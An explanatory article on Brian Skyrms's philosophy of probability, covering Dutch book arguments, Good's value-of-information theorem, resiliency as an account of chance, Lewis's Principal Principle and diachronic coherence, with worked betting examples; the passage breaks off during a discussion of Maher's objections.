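# Brian Skyrms on the value of knowledge, dynamic coherence and rational updating

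## Belief, bets and the value of information before Skyrms

Brian Skyrms (born 1938) is an American philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who works on probability, decision theory and game theory. Starting in the late 1970s, he studied three connected questions: what it means to believe in an objective chance, what makes a change of belief rational, and why information that costs nothing is worth having. Other researchers have since used some of his results in formal models of AI agents.

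Much of what Skyrms needed existed by the early 1970s. Philosophers and statisticians had a theory of degrees of belief, a betting argument for it, a standard rule for learning from evidence, and a newer rule for learning from uncertain evidence. The statistician I. J. Good had also given a short proof that a rational agent never does worse, in expectation, by accepting free information before choosing.

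### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents the usual requirement that credences behave like probabilities. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. An agent's credences in its members should be non-negative and add up to 1, and the credence that one of several members is true should be the sum of the credences in each.

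Credences bear on action through expected utility, the average of an act's possible payoffs weighted by credence. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the example of a bet that gains $1 if the racehorse Red Rum wins and loses $1 otherwise. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility and the bettor has credence c that Red Rum will win, the bet's expected utility is c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. Not betting has an expected utility of 0, so betting is better exactly when c is above 1/2.

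The statistician Leonard Savage gave this way of choosing its standard form in 1954. In his framework, an act and a state of the world together determine an outcome. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises Savage's main result. If the set of acts is rich enough, anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility relative to a single assignment of probabilities.

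There is also a more direct argument that credences should be probabilities. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Suppose an agent's credence in a proposition sets the price she will pay for a bet on it. With credence 0.75 in A, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. Suppose she also has credence 0.30 in not-A, so her credences add up to more than 1. She will then pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book.

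As in the example, anyone whose betting prices break the probability rules is open to a Dutch book. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the rules guarantees a loss. The connection to rationality is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists some of the obvious objections: the agent can refuse to bet, she may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her, and a confused or generous bookmaker could take the other side of every bet and hand her a sure profit.

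These complaints count against the claim that incoherent people will actually lose money. Ramsey instead treated the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the sure loss as a symptom of a deeper inconsistency, and Skyrms sided with him in *Coherence*. In the example above, the two tickets together guarantee $100. The agent would pay $105 for that guarantee when it comes as two tickets but $100 when it comes as one. She has put two prices on the same thing, whether or not anyone ever offers her a bet.

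A more difficult objection is that the price of two bets together need not equal the sum of their separate prices. A bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more than a bet that pays the sow plus a bet that pays the boar, because the pair can breed. Skyrms answered that the argument should add utilities, not physical goods. Payoffs measured in utility already include any extra value the pair has. He recognised that this mostly shifts the dispute, since a critic of the Dutch book argument now has to attack the theory of utility it relies on.

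### Learning with and without certainty

De Finetti's bets also give a meaning to conditional credence. The credence in A given e is the fair price, c, of a $1 ticket on A that buyer and seller agree to call off, with a full refund, if e is false. The ticket is worth $1 if A and e are both true, c if e is false, and nothing otherwise. So c must equal Pr(A and e) + c × Pr(not e), which rearranges to c = Pr(A and e)/Pr(e).

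Conditioning is the rule that an agent who learns e for certain, and nothing else, should adopt her prior credences conditional on e as her new credences. She sets her credence in every possibility that e excludes to 0 and scales up the rest of her credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the rule with a horse race. Horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow, and rain and sun are equally likely. A is 3/4 likely to win in the rain, and B is 3/4 likely to win in the sun. The four possibilities are rain and A wins (3/8), rain and B wins (1/8), sun and A wins (1/8), and sun and B wins (3/8). An accurate forecast of rain eliminates the two sunny cases and doubles the probabilities of the other two, so the credence that A will win rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

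Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditioning, but neither gave an explicit betting argument for it. Conditional bets, which are called off if their condition is not met, constrain only the prices an agent sets at one time. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that this does not require tomorrow's credences to match today's conditional ones. A betting argument for that requirement needed bets placed at different times.

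Another limitation of conditioning is that it requires the agent to become certain of something, which experience often doesn't allow. In Richard Jeffrey's example from the 1960s, an observer sees a piece of cloth by candlelight. This changes the observer's opinion about the cloth's colour without making them certain of it, and there may be no sentence that captures exactly what they saw.

Jeffrey's answer was probability kinematics. The agent's credences over some partition shift, and her credences conditional on each member of the partition stay fixed. Suppose the thing in the candlelight is a jellybean. The agent thinks a red one is 0.8 likely to be cinnamon and a bean of any other colour 0.1 likely. Before looking, she gives red a credence of 0.5, so her credence in cinnamon is

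0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

After a look in bad light her credence in red is 0.7. The 0.8 and the 0.1 have not moved, so her credence in cinnamon becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59.

If the light had been good enough to make her certain of red, the same sum would have given 0.8, as conditioning does. Conditioning is the special case in which one member of the partition gets probability 1.

The rule applies only if the experience bears on flavour solely through colour. If the agent also smells cinnamon, the 0.8 and the 0.1 should change too, and colour is the wrong partition to use. The rule also takes the new credence of 0.7 as an input and does not determine whether the look justified it. Skyrms observed in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) that when there are finitely many possibilities and each has positive credence, any change of belief counts as probability kinematics on the partition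 that separates them all. The rule therefore constrains changes of belief only when the partition is coarser than that.

### Good's theorem

Nothing so far explains why an agent should want evidence. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer used this question to challenge the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Suppose a racehorse called Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another relative to that fact plus many others. On the logical view both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet using the figure based on more evidence. John Maynard Keynes had raised much the same question in 1921 and admitted that it puzzled him.

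Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note. He treated probabilities as an agent's credences and worked within Savage's decision theory. An agent must choose one act from a list. She can choose now, or first make a free observation, update by conditioning on the result, and then choose from the same list. Good proved that the expected utility of observing first is never lower than that of choosing now.

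The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. Let a be an act, s a state of the world, e a possible result of the observation, and U(a, s) the utility of doing a in state s. Let g(e, a) be the sum, over all states, of Pr(s and e) × U(a, s). This is the part of a's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e.

If the agent chooses now, she has to pick a single act for all the results together. An act's expected utility is the sum of its parts, so her best choice is worth

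the maximum over a of [the sum over e of g(e, a)].

If she observes first and sees e, she values each act at the sum of Pr(s given e) × U(a, s), which equals g(e, a)/Pr(e), and picks the highest. Looking ahead, she weights that value by Pr(e), the chance of seeing e. The Pr(e) cancels, and observing first is worth

the sum over e of [the maximum over a of g(e, a)].

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For each result e, the best act for that result does at least as well as the act that is best if she chooses at once. Adding up over all the results shows that the sum of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, which is the theorem. The two are equal only if some single act is among the best whatever the result, in which case the observation could not have improved the choice.

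Ahmed and Salow draw a comparison with a government that wants to maximise total net income. It could impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state whichever regime suits that state best. The state-by-state scheme cannot yield less income than the national one, since the national regime is an option for every state.

Neth illustrates the theorem with a numerical example using the two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 otherwise. The bettor can back A, back B or play safe, which pays $0, and she can hear the weather report before choosing. The table gives g for each act and each report.

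| Report | Bet on A | Bet on B | Play safe | Best act for this report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/8 | −5/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Sun | −5/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Total | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The top left entry, for instance, is 3/8 × $1 − 1/8 × $2. The best of the first three totals is 0, for playing safe, and that is the most someone who has to choose now can expect. Someone who hears the report first can take the best entry in each row, and those entries add up to $1/4, so the report is worth 25 cents.

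Hearing the forecast does not guarantee a better result, since a bettor who hears "rain" and backs A will still lose $2 one time in four. Some reports that seem relevant also have no value. If the bettor has credence p that a horse will win, a bet on it has an expected value of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. If a forecast never raised her credence in any horse above 3/5, she would play safe whatever she heard, so the forecast would have zero value.

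Good's theorem showed that gathering new evidence is worthwhile, but Ayer had asked why one should use all the evidence one already has. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, the theorem applies to that too. The proof relies on some assumptions that Good left implicit, including that the agent is certain she will update by conditioning.

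### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

Ramsey, who died in January 1930, had a version of the theorem before Good did. Skyrms found it among Ramsey's papers, in two manuscript pages on "Weight or the Value of Knowledge". Torsell dates the discovery to 1986 and places it in Cambridge, but Skyrms thanks the archive at the University of Pittsburgh for permission to print Ramsey's diagram.

Ramsey's argument is geometric, and the horse race can illustrate it. Consider a curve showing the expected utility of the bettor's best act for each credence p that A will win. The curve starts at 1 when p is 0, since she can back B and be sure of winning. It falls to 0 at p = 1/3, stays flat until p = 2/3, and climbs back to 1 at p = 1. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it. The weather report will move p from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal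 chances. The curve has height 1/4 at both of those points, so the line joining them is also at height 1/4 when p = 1/2. The curve is at 0 there, and the gap of 1/4 between the line and the curve is the value of the report.

In Ramsey's version the agent can adjust her act continuously, as one might adjust the size of a stake, and under his assumptions the curve has no flat stretches, so any evidence that shifts her credence has some value. Ramsey also allowed for evidence that raises or lowers the probability of a proposition without settling it, which Skyrms saw as close in spirit to Jeffrey's kinematics. Ramsey had taken notes on an 1851 paper by W. F. Donkin that partly anticipates Jeffrey's rule. According to the passage he copied, when new information changes the probabilities of some hypotheses and has no other bearing on the rest, the probabilities of the rest keep the same ratios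 to one another.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, after a year in Cambridge, where she probably read Ramsey's then unpublished essay "Truth and Probability". She asked why people are more satisfied with a probability that takes more particulars into account. A card lying face down has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king, but a mark on its back might change that to 1/5. As Torsell reconstructs her answer, she argued that the total expected gain from a series of bets is at least as large for a bettor with more information as for one with less. She also gave a version about actual winnings, but it depends on the much stronger assumption that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies.

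Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the 1954 book in which he set out his decision theory. Good did not claim much originality, and named Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decisions and a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley as partial anticipations. Skyrms added Savage and Ramsey to that list, and Torsell has since argued that Hosiasson belongs on it too.

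## Chance as belief that withstands new evidence, 1977 to 1991

Someone who says that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads seems to be describing the coin. But if probabilities are credences, it is hard to see how she could be describing more than her own state of mind. Skyrms addressed this problem in *Resiliency, Propensities, and Causal Necessity* (1977) and again in his book *Causal Necessity* (1980). He proposed that believing in a chance means having a credence that further evidence would hardly change.

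### Frequencies and plain credences

The probabilities that appear in laws of nature might be relative frequencies, reflections of our credences, or a basic theoretical notion. Skyrms (1981), in *Statistical Laws and Personal Propensities*, rejected the first option and argued for the second. He called these probabilities "propensities", whatever they turn out to be.

Actual frequencies can easily differ from the chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Imagining an endless series of tosses doesn't help much with this problem. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that no single series would have come about if someone had tossed the coin forever. Many different series might have come about, with different frequencies. He cited Skyrms's 1977 paper, among other works, on this point.

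*Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood* (2006) objects to equating the belief that the chance of heads is 1/2 with credence 1/2 in heads, because an agent can have the credence without the belief. Suppose she knows that a coin is weighted so that its chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and she thinks these equally likely. Her credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that the chance isn't 1/2.

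### How to measure resiliency

Compare that coin with a second one, which she knows to be fair. Her credence in heads is 1/2 for both, but the two credences would respond differently to evidence. Skyrms's measure of this difference starts with a proposition q, a probability a for q, and a list of factors that might bear on q. The resiliency of "Pr(q) = a" over that list is

1 − the largest value of |a − Pr(q given B)|.

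Here B is any combination of the listed factors built with "and", "or" and "not". Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017), in *The double life of probability*, states that each B must be logically consistent with both q and not-q. Without this condition, q itself could be on the list. Conditioning on q would then raise its probability to 1, so no chance between 0 and 1 would count as fully stable.

Let q be "the next toss lands heads", and let the only factor be the result of one earlier toss. For the fair coin, the earlier toss makes no difference. The credence stays at 0.5 and the resiliency is 1. For the weighted coin, an observed head raises the agent's credence that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.9. Her credence in another head becomes

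0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A tail would have taken her credence to 0.18, an equally large shift of 0.32, so the resiliency is 0.68. With two earlier tosses on the list, two heads or two tails produce the largest shift. Two heads raise her credence to about 0.89, which lowers the resiliency to 0.61. The resiliency can never fall below 0.6, however many earlier tosses are on the list, because no run of results can take her credence above 0.9 or below 0.1.

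When resiliency is low, an agent can often gain from seeking more evidence. The entry *credal resilience* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, connects resilience to the value of information in this way. Suppose the agent can bet on heads, on tails, or not at all, and that, as in the horse race, a bet wins $1 or loses $2. With a credence of 1/2 she should decline. After watching one toss of the weighted coin, she can bet on whichever side came up and expect to gain 0.82 × $1 − 0.18 × $2 = $0.46. She gains nothing from watching a toss of the fair coin.

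### The paradox of ideal evidence

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper used a similar case against the view that probability measures a person's knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a penny has credence 1/2 in heads. She then reads a report of a huge number of tosses, about half of them heads. This is close to the best evidence anyone could have about a coin, but her credence in heads is still 1/2. The report was irrelevant if judged by that credence alone. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

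Evidence can change the resiliency of a credence while leaving the credence itself the same. Suppose the agent picks one of the two coins above at random, without knowing which. Her credence in heads is 1/2, and a single head would raise it to 0.66, so its resiliency over one toss is 0.84. She then tosses the coin 20 times and gets 10 heads. Her credence in heads is again 1/2, but the odds are now about 27,000 to 1 that she has the fair coin. Another head would move her credence by only about a hundred-thousandth, so its resiliency has risen to almost exactly 1.

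The tosses also changed her opinion about the chance of heads, but Skyrms could not start from that because chance was what he wanted to explain. He could describe the same change in terms of resiliency over further tosses, without mentioning chances.

The paradox is related to an older puzzle about the amount of evidence behind a probability, which Keynes called the "weight" of an argument. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, recounts an example from Charles Sanders Peirce. Half the beans in a sample from a bag are red. A sample of 1,000 beans surely justifies more confidence that half the bag is red than a sample of 2 does. Suppose an observer starts out treating every proportion of red beans as equally likely, and returns each bean before drawing the next. Her credence that the next bean is red is 1/2 after either sample. One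 more red bean would raise it to 0.6 after the small sample and to 0.5005 after the large one, so the resiliencies are 0.9 and 0.9995.

Peden prefers a rival measure from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who represented probabilities by intervals. On his measure, weight is 1 minus the width of the interval, so an interval from 0.47 to 0.53 has a weight of 0.94. Kyburg's measure depends on how precise a probability the present evidence supports, while Skyrms's depends on how far new evidence could shift the probability. Peden uses Kyburg's measure to give Popper a different answer.

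### Laws and accidents

Skyrms also wanted resiliency to explain why some generalisations are laws and others are accidents. Every coin in someone's pocket may be a 1-cent piece, but that would stop being true if she added a 2-euro coin. A law should remain true under many more changes of circumstance.

According to *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood*, Skyrms holds that "it is a law that Fs are Gs" can mean that a probability of 1 for "if F, then G" has high resiliency. The list of factors has to be broad and include F and G themselves. An example shows why it must include F. Suppose a coin has a probability of 0.02 of being in a pocket, and half the coins in the pocket are 1-cent pieces. The conditional "if the coin is in the pocket, it is a 1-cent piece", read as "either it isn't in the pocket or it is a 1-cent piece", has a probability of 0.99, mostly because the coin is probably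 somewhere else. Given that the coin is in the pocket, the probability drops to 0.5. The resiliency of a probability of 1 is therefore at most 0.5, so "all coins in the pocket are 1-cent pieces" is a poor candidate for a law.

Someone who has just counted the coins and found only 1-cent pieces would pass that test. She would fail on another factor, such as a friend having slipped in some change since. But the combination "in the pocket and not a 1-cent piece" cannot count against her, because the consistency clause excludes anything that contradicts the conditional.

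Dziurosz-Serafinowicz reports several reasons Skyrms gave for caring about resiliency in science. One was Francis Bacon's advice to test a law by varying the circumstances it leaves out. Another was that resiliency makes the necessity of a law a matter of degree. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell later defended a similar view, on which Mendel's laws of heredity are more stable than a generalisation about pocket coins but less stable than fundamental physics. Skyrms also tied resiliency to confirmation, holding that evidence supports a statistical law to the extent that we should expect the law's probability to be resilient.

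On this account, a law can have exceptions. "Ice cubes melt in warm water" can be a law even if one ice cube somewhere doesn't melt. This suits statistical laws and rough everyday ones, but it leaves out the stricter idea that a law of nature has no exceptions.

### Lewis and the Principal Principle

Lewis credited Skyrms with the term "resiliency" but used the idea for a different purpose. He assumed that objective chances exist and asked how beliefs about them should guide other beliefs. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon. She also knows that its centre of mass is off and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis argued that if she remains sure about the chance, her credence in heads should remain 50%, because the evidence bears on the outcome only through the chance.

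There is a limit to this. If a fairly reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, her credence in heads should be close to 1, even though she is still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. Lewis therefore restricted the claim to "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that affects credence in an outcome only through credence about its chance. His Principal Principle applies to any reasonable initial credence function C. If X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is compatible with X and admissible at t, then

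C(A given X and E) = x.

An agent who is unsure of an event's chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In Lewis's example, she gives credence 0.27 to a 50% chance of heads, 0.22 to a 35% chance and 0.51 to an 80% chance, so her credence in heads should be 0.62.

The witness is a problem for Skyrms's measure too. The report is logically consistent with both heads and tails, so his clause does not exclude it. If the witness is right 95% of the time, the report moves a credence from 0.5 to 0.95. The coin's chance is resilient only if we leave the witness off the list of factors. Lewis had a principled reason for excluding such evidence, but he did not define admissibility. He said that facts about history up to the time in question are normally admissible, as are hypotheses about how chance depends on history. In both accounts, someone has to judge which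 evidence counts.

### Stability and the chance set-up

In *Stability and chance*, Skyrms (1991) developed a suggestion that de Finetti made in 1931. The possible chances of an event are an agent's credences in it conditional on different specifications of the chance set-up, which for a coin might include its shape and weighting. The specifications should be chosen with stability in mind.

The weighted coin has two specifications, one for each weighting. Her credence in heads is 0.9 given the first and 0.1 given the second. Neither gives 0.5, so the account correctly implies that she is certain the chance isn't 1/2. Given either specification, earlier tosses no longer affect her credence, so its resiliency over those tosses is 1. A specification that included only the coin's colour would have left her credence at 0.5, which a single toss could shift to 0.82.

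Skyrms generalized the idea using a mathematical result called the ergodic decomposition. Suppose an agent's probabilities for a sequence of tosses stay the same when the sequence is shifted by one toss. Under suitable conditions, her credences are a weighted average of components that have the same symmetry and cannot be split further. For the weighted coin, the components are a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads and one with a 0.1 probability. The components act as the possible chances, and the weights are her credences about which of them is correct. The agent's own opinions therefore largely determine the specifications.

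A version of Lewis's principle now follows almost immediately. If "the chance of heads is 0.9" just means that some specification is true conditional on which her credence in heads is 0.9, then her credence in heads given that chance must be 0.9. Lewis, following Jeffrey, had also described chance as credence conditional on part of the truth. But the part he chose included a complete theory of how chance depends on history, so his description didn't explain chance in other terms.

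Doing without such a theory creates a problem. *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood* contains an objection to an account it attributes to Skyrms, in which the specifications are complete histories up to a given time. On that account, someone who knew the whole history could have no doubts about the chances. Yet it seems possible to know how every past toss landed and still wonder whether the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.51. Adding facts about frequencies to the specifications doesn't solve this, since theories with different chances can be consistent with the same frequencies.

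### Which factors, and whose probability?

Resiliency depends heavily on the list. The agent who tossed a coin 20 times and got 10 heads was almost certain it was fair. Her credence in heads has a resiliency of nearly 1 over one more toss. Over 20 more tosses it is only about 0.72, because the list now includes 20 heads in a row, which would raise her credence to 0.78. If the list includes the coin's exact motion, and that motion settles how it will land, resiliency falls to 0.5, the lowest possible for a probability of 1/2.

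Skyrms accepted that resiliency is always relative to a list, but Lewis thought this disqualified it as an account of real chance. Lewis allowed that Skyrms and Jeffrey had explained what a determinist means by calling a coin fair, but he called the result "counterfeit" chance because it is relative to a partition, a way of dividing up the possibilities, and is not something we would want in fundamental physics. Nick Bostrom, in *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, replied that Lewis's own chances are also relative to a partition, the one made up of histories and theories of chance. Genes and interest rates aren't part of fundamental physics either, and people thought of coin tosses as chance events long before quantum mechanics. This reply seems to show that being relative to a partition isn't a fatal flaw, though it leaves open which partition to use.

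Another difficulty is that the measure depends only on the largest shift. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives the example of a cup of coffee cooling. Almost every arrangement of its molecules leads to cooling, so learning the actual arrangement would almost never change the prediction much. But a few arrangements would make the coffee heat up. If the list includes them, conditioning on one takes the probability of cooling from nearly 1 to 0, and Skyrms's measure gives a resiliency close to 0. A measure based on the average shift would fit this example better.

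High resiliency also doesn't determine a single chance. If the resiliency of "Pr(heads) = 0.5" is 1, that of "Pr(heads) = 0.51" over the same list is 0.99, yet a coin can't have both chances. Choosing the value with the highest resiliency would give 0.5 here, but it would also give 0.5 for the weighted coin, so that resiliency must also be high.

A remaining worry is that resiliency describes how settled someone's opinion is, not the coin. A stubborn person could have a very resilient credence that is badly wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the opposite case, in which someone who knows a coin's exact initial conditions is certain how it will land. He points out that the objective probability of heads could still be 1/2. Skyrms meant his account to be about credence, so he could accept part of this objection, but he would then need to explain why the stubborn person is mistaken about the coin.

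Bostrom responded by removing actual believers from the definition. A proposition has an objective probability of x, relative to a set of true propositions, if every reasonable credence function gives it probability x conditional on that set. He reserved the word "chance" for objective probabilities that follow from laws. The stubborn person's beliefs then don't affect the objective probability, but the definition depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

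### Chances that maximise resiliency

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's later paper, *Divergent Level-Relative Chances and the General Principle*, treats resiliency as a property of chances themselves, without claiming that chances are credences. It uses resiliency to make Lewis's admissibility a matter of degree. Evidence is admissible to the degree that the chance is resilient over it. For example, a die has a 1/6 chance of landing on 2. Yesterday's roll doesn't affect that chance, so evidence about it is admissible to degree 1. Learning that the result will be even raises the probability to 1/3, which gives a degree of 5/6. A prediction of 2 from a perfectly reliable crystal ball raises it to 1, which gives a degree of 1/6. This order is sensible, although one might have expected the crystal ball's prediction to score 0.

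His 2017 thesis goes further and requires chances to be as resilient as possible. It measures resilience by summing the squared differences between a whole set of chances and the refined chances that take some further fact into account. A set of chances is inadmissible if another set is closer to the refined chances whatever the further fact turns out to be, provided that no set improves on that other set in the same way.

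One of his examples is a coin loaded with iron, tossed near an electromagnet that may be on or off. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.8 with the magnet on and 0.3 with it off. An overall chance of 0.9 is inadmissible, because 0.8 is closer to both figures. Any chance between 0.3 and 0.8 is admissible, since moving closer to one figure means moving away from the other. More generally, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proved that the admissible chances are the weighted averages of the refined chances. With a further assumption about the refined chances, he showed that the present chance must equal the expected later chance.

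The proof holds the refined chances fixed while it compares different overall chances, although one would normally expect the refined chances to depend on the overall ones. Skyrms replied that a rule for refining chances might respond only to the new facts. That is possible, but it narrows the argument's reach. If conditioning produces the refined chances, the averaging requirement follows from the probability rules alone, without resiliency. The argument therefore matters only if chances are refined in some other way, which he did not specify. He also noted a matching requirement for beliefs, that a person's present credence should equal the credence she expects to have later.

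## How a coherent agent changes its beliefs, from 1980 to the present

No one-time Dutch book can be made against someone merely because she has one coherent set of credences on Monday and a completely different coherent set on Tuesday, for no reason. Hacking made this complaint in 1967 and argued that no betting argument could show that such a change is irrational. Kyburg also made the complaint in 1978. He read the betting theory as implying that the history of a person's beliefs had no bearing on whether she was rational.

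By then Lewis had found the missing argument, and the philosopher Paul Teller had published it in 1973.

### Lewis's bets

*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) presents the argument in a setting that lasts three days. Today the agent posts prices that match her credences and trades at them. Tomorrow she observes whether e is true. The day after, she posts new prices, using an updating rule that she fixed in advance and that everyone knows.

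Suppose an agent has Pr(e) = 0.5 and Pr(A given e) = 0.8, but her rule will give A a credence of only 0.6 if she observes e. Today a bettor sells her three tickets at her prices. If e is true, he buys the first ticket back at her new price.

| Ticket | Price today | What she gets if e is false | What she gets if e is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if A and e are both true | $0.40 | $0 | $0.60, from the bettor |
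| $0.80 if e is false | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0 |
| $0.20 if e is true | $0.10 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

She loses 10 cents either way. Whether A is true makes no difference, because by then she no longer holds a ticket on it. In general the loss is the gap between the two credences multiplied by Pr(e), here 0.2 × 0.5. If her rule had given a credence above 0.8, the bettor would have made the same trades in reverse.

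The first two tickets together are a bet on A at a price of $0.80, with a refund if e is false. The agent buys that bet today for $0.80 and, if e is true, sells it back for $0.60. Without the third ticket, she would lose money only if e is true. The third ticket spreads the loss over both cases. As with one-time Dutch books, Skyrms treated the lost money as a symptom of an underlying fault, which is that the agent has two prices for the same conditional bet.

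This shows that an agent who follows any other rule can be exploited. In 1987 Skyrms showed the converse, that an agent with coherent prices who conditions can't be. Such an agent will trade tickets on A at $0.80 after observing e. The bettor could have had the same deal before the observation, as a bet on A conditional on e at $0.80. Waiting therefore gains him nothing that he couldn't get by placing all his bets at once, and Kemeny and Lehman had already shown that bets placed together can't exploit coherent prices.

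### Learning in bad light

Lewis's agent becomes certain of e. The agent who looked at a jellybean in bad light only raised her credence that it was red to 0.7, and by probability kinematics her credence that it was cinnamon became 0.59.

To construct a Dutch book for this case, Skyrms imagined that someone later turns up the lights and announces the true colour. He assumed that once she knows the colour, what she saw in the dim light no longer affects her credence about the flavour. Her credence in cinnamon will be 0.8 if the bean is red and 0.1 if it isn't. This was his way of requiring that the look bear on flavour only through colour.

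Suppose that after the dim look she has credence 0.7 in red but 0.65 in cinnamon. A bettor sells her a $1 ticket on cinnamon for $0.65. He also pays her $0.49 for a ticket that pays $0.70 if the bean is red. When the lights come up, he buys back the cinnamon ticket at her new price. If the bean is red, she receives $0.80 for it and pays out $0.70. If it isn't, she receives $0.10 and pays out nothing. In both cases she loses 6 cents, the difference between 0.65 and 0.59. Any other departure from 0.59 would cost her money in the same way.

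The conclusion depends on the assumption about colour. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, agreed with Jeffrey that without it there is no argument for kinematics. He added that conditioning is no better off, since the argument for conditioning on e also assumes that e is all the agent learns.

Following Jeffrey's rule also isn't enough to protect the agent from a sure loss. Suppose her credence in red is 0.5 today and she knows that a look in dim light tomorrow will move it to either 0.6 or 0.7. A bettor can buy a ticket on red from her today for $0.50 and sell it back to her tomorrow for at least $0.60. To avoid such losses, she needs some limit on how she expects her credences to change.

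### Condition M

Skyrms found that limit by starting from a market with no probabilities. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can take $3 today for an orange to be delivered tomorrow, spend $1 on an apple and keep $2. Tomorrow the apple will sell for at least $1, which is enough to buy the orange. Trades like this are possible whenever today's prices aren't a weighted combination of tomorrow's possible prices. If the goods are tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true, their prices are credences, so ruling out such trades requires today's credences to be a weighted combination of tomorrow's possible credences.

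Consider two such tickets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in q is a. The other pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in q is a and q is also true. If tomorrow's credence turns out to be something else, both tickets are worthless. If it is a, the first is worth $1 and the second $a. So the second is worth a times as much as the first in every case, and today's prices have to keep that ratio. Dividing one price by the other gives condition M:

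Pr(q, given that tomorrow's credence in q will be a) = a.

The statistician Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published betting arguments for this requirement in 1983 and 1984, and van Fraassen called it Reflection. Reflection implies that today's credence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each is. In the jellybean case, no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.7 equals 0.5.

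Condition M leaves open how the agent gets from one credence to the next. She might condition, use kinematics, or change her mind in a way that fits no formula, as Jeffrey's radical probabilism allows. Skyrms also reversed Hacking's complaint by taking coherence over time as basic and deriving the rules for credences at a single time from it, with the added assumption that the truth about every ticket eventually comes out. Someone who doubts that every mathematical statement will be settled could reject that assumption, along with some of the classical probability rules, and still accept the requirement on prices.

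### Ulysses and the drinker

Some sensible people violate condition M. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would convince him that he could safely sail towards them. He also knew that ships that sailed towards them were wrecked. His credence in a safe voyage, given that he would soon be sure of one, was rightly close to 0, so he had his crew tie him to the mast.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gave a more ordinary example. You are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks you would think you could. If you also know that you are going to have the ten drinks, condition M requires you to be certain now that you'll be able to drive safely after them. Van Fraassen had defended the condition by comparing a credence to a promise, which a person of integrity stands behind even before making it. Maher thought a better comparison was with someone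 who says that it would be foolish to make a certain promise, but who isn't planning to break her word.

He concluded from cases like these that an agent regards a future change of belief as learning exactly when she satisfies condition M with respect to it. The point isn't limited to drugs. If a smooth talker who knows nothing about a coin made you certain how it will land, you wouldn't call that learning either. This seems the best way to read the condition, and it matters for the value of information. But it means that the betting argument can't establish condition M as a rule for every change of belief.

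### Seeing the loss coming

Maher thought the betting argument fails because you can foresee the loss and avoid it. Suppose there is an even chance that you will have the ten drinks. A bettor offers you a bet that wins 2 units if you drink and can't drive safely, loses 2 if you drink and can, and loses 1 if you stay sober. The bet looks good now because its expected gain is 0.5. If you get drunk, he will offer a second bet, which wins 1 if you can drive safely and loses 3 if you can't. You will accept it, so taking the first bet means losing 1 unit whatever happens. But you can work this out beforehand, so you turn down the first bet and lose nothing. The philosopher Isaac Levi had made the same point in 1987.

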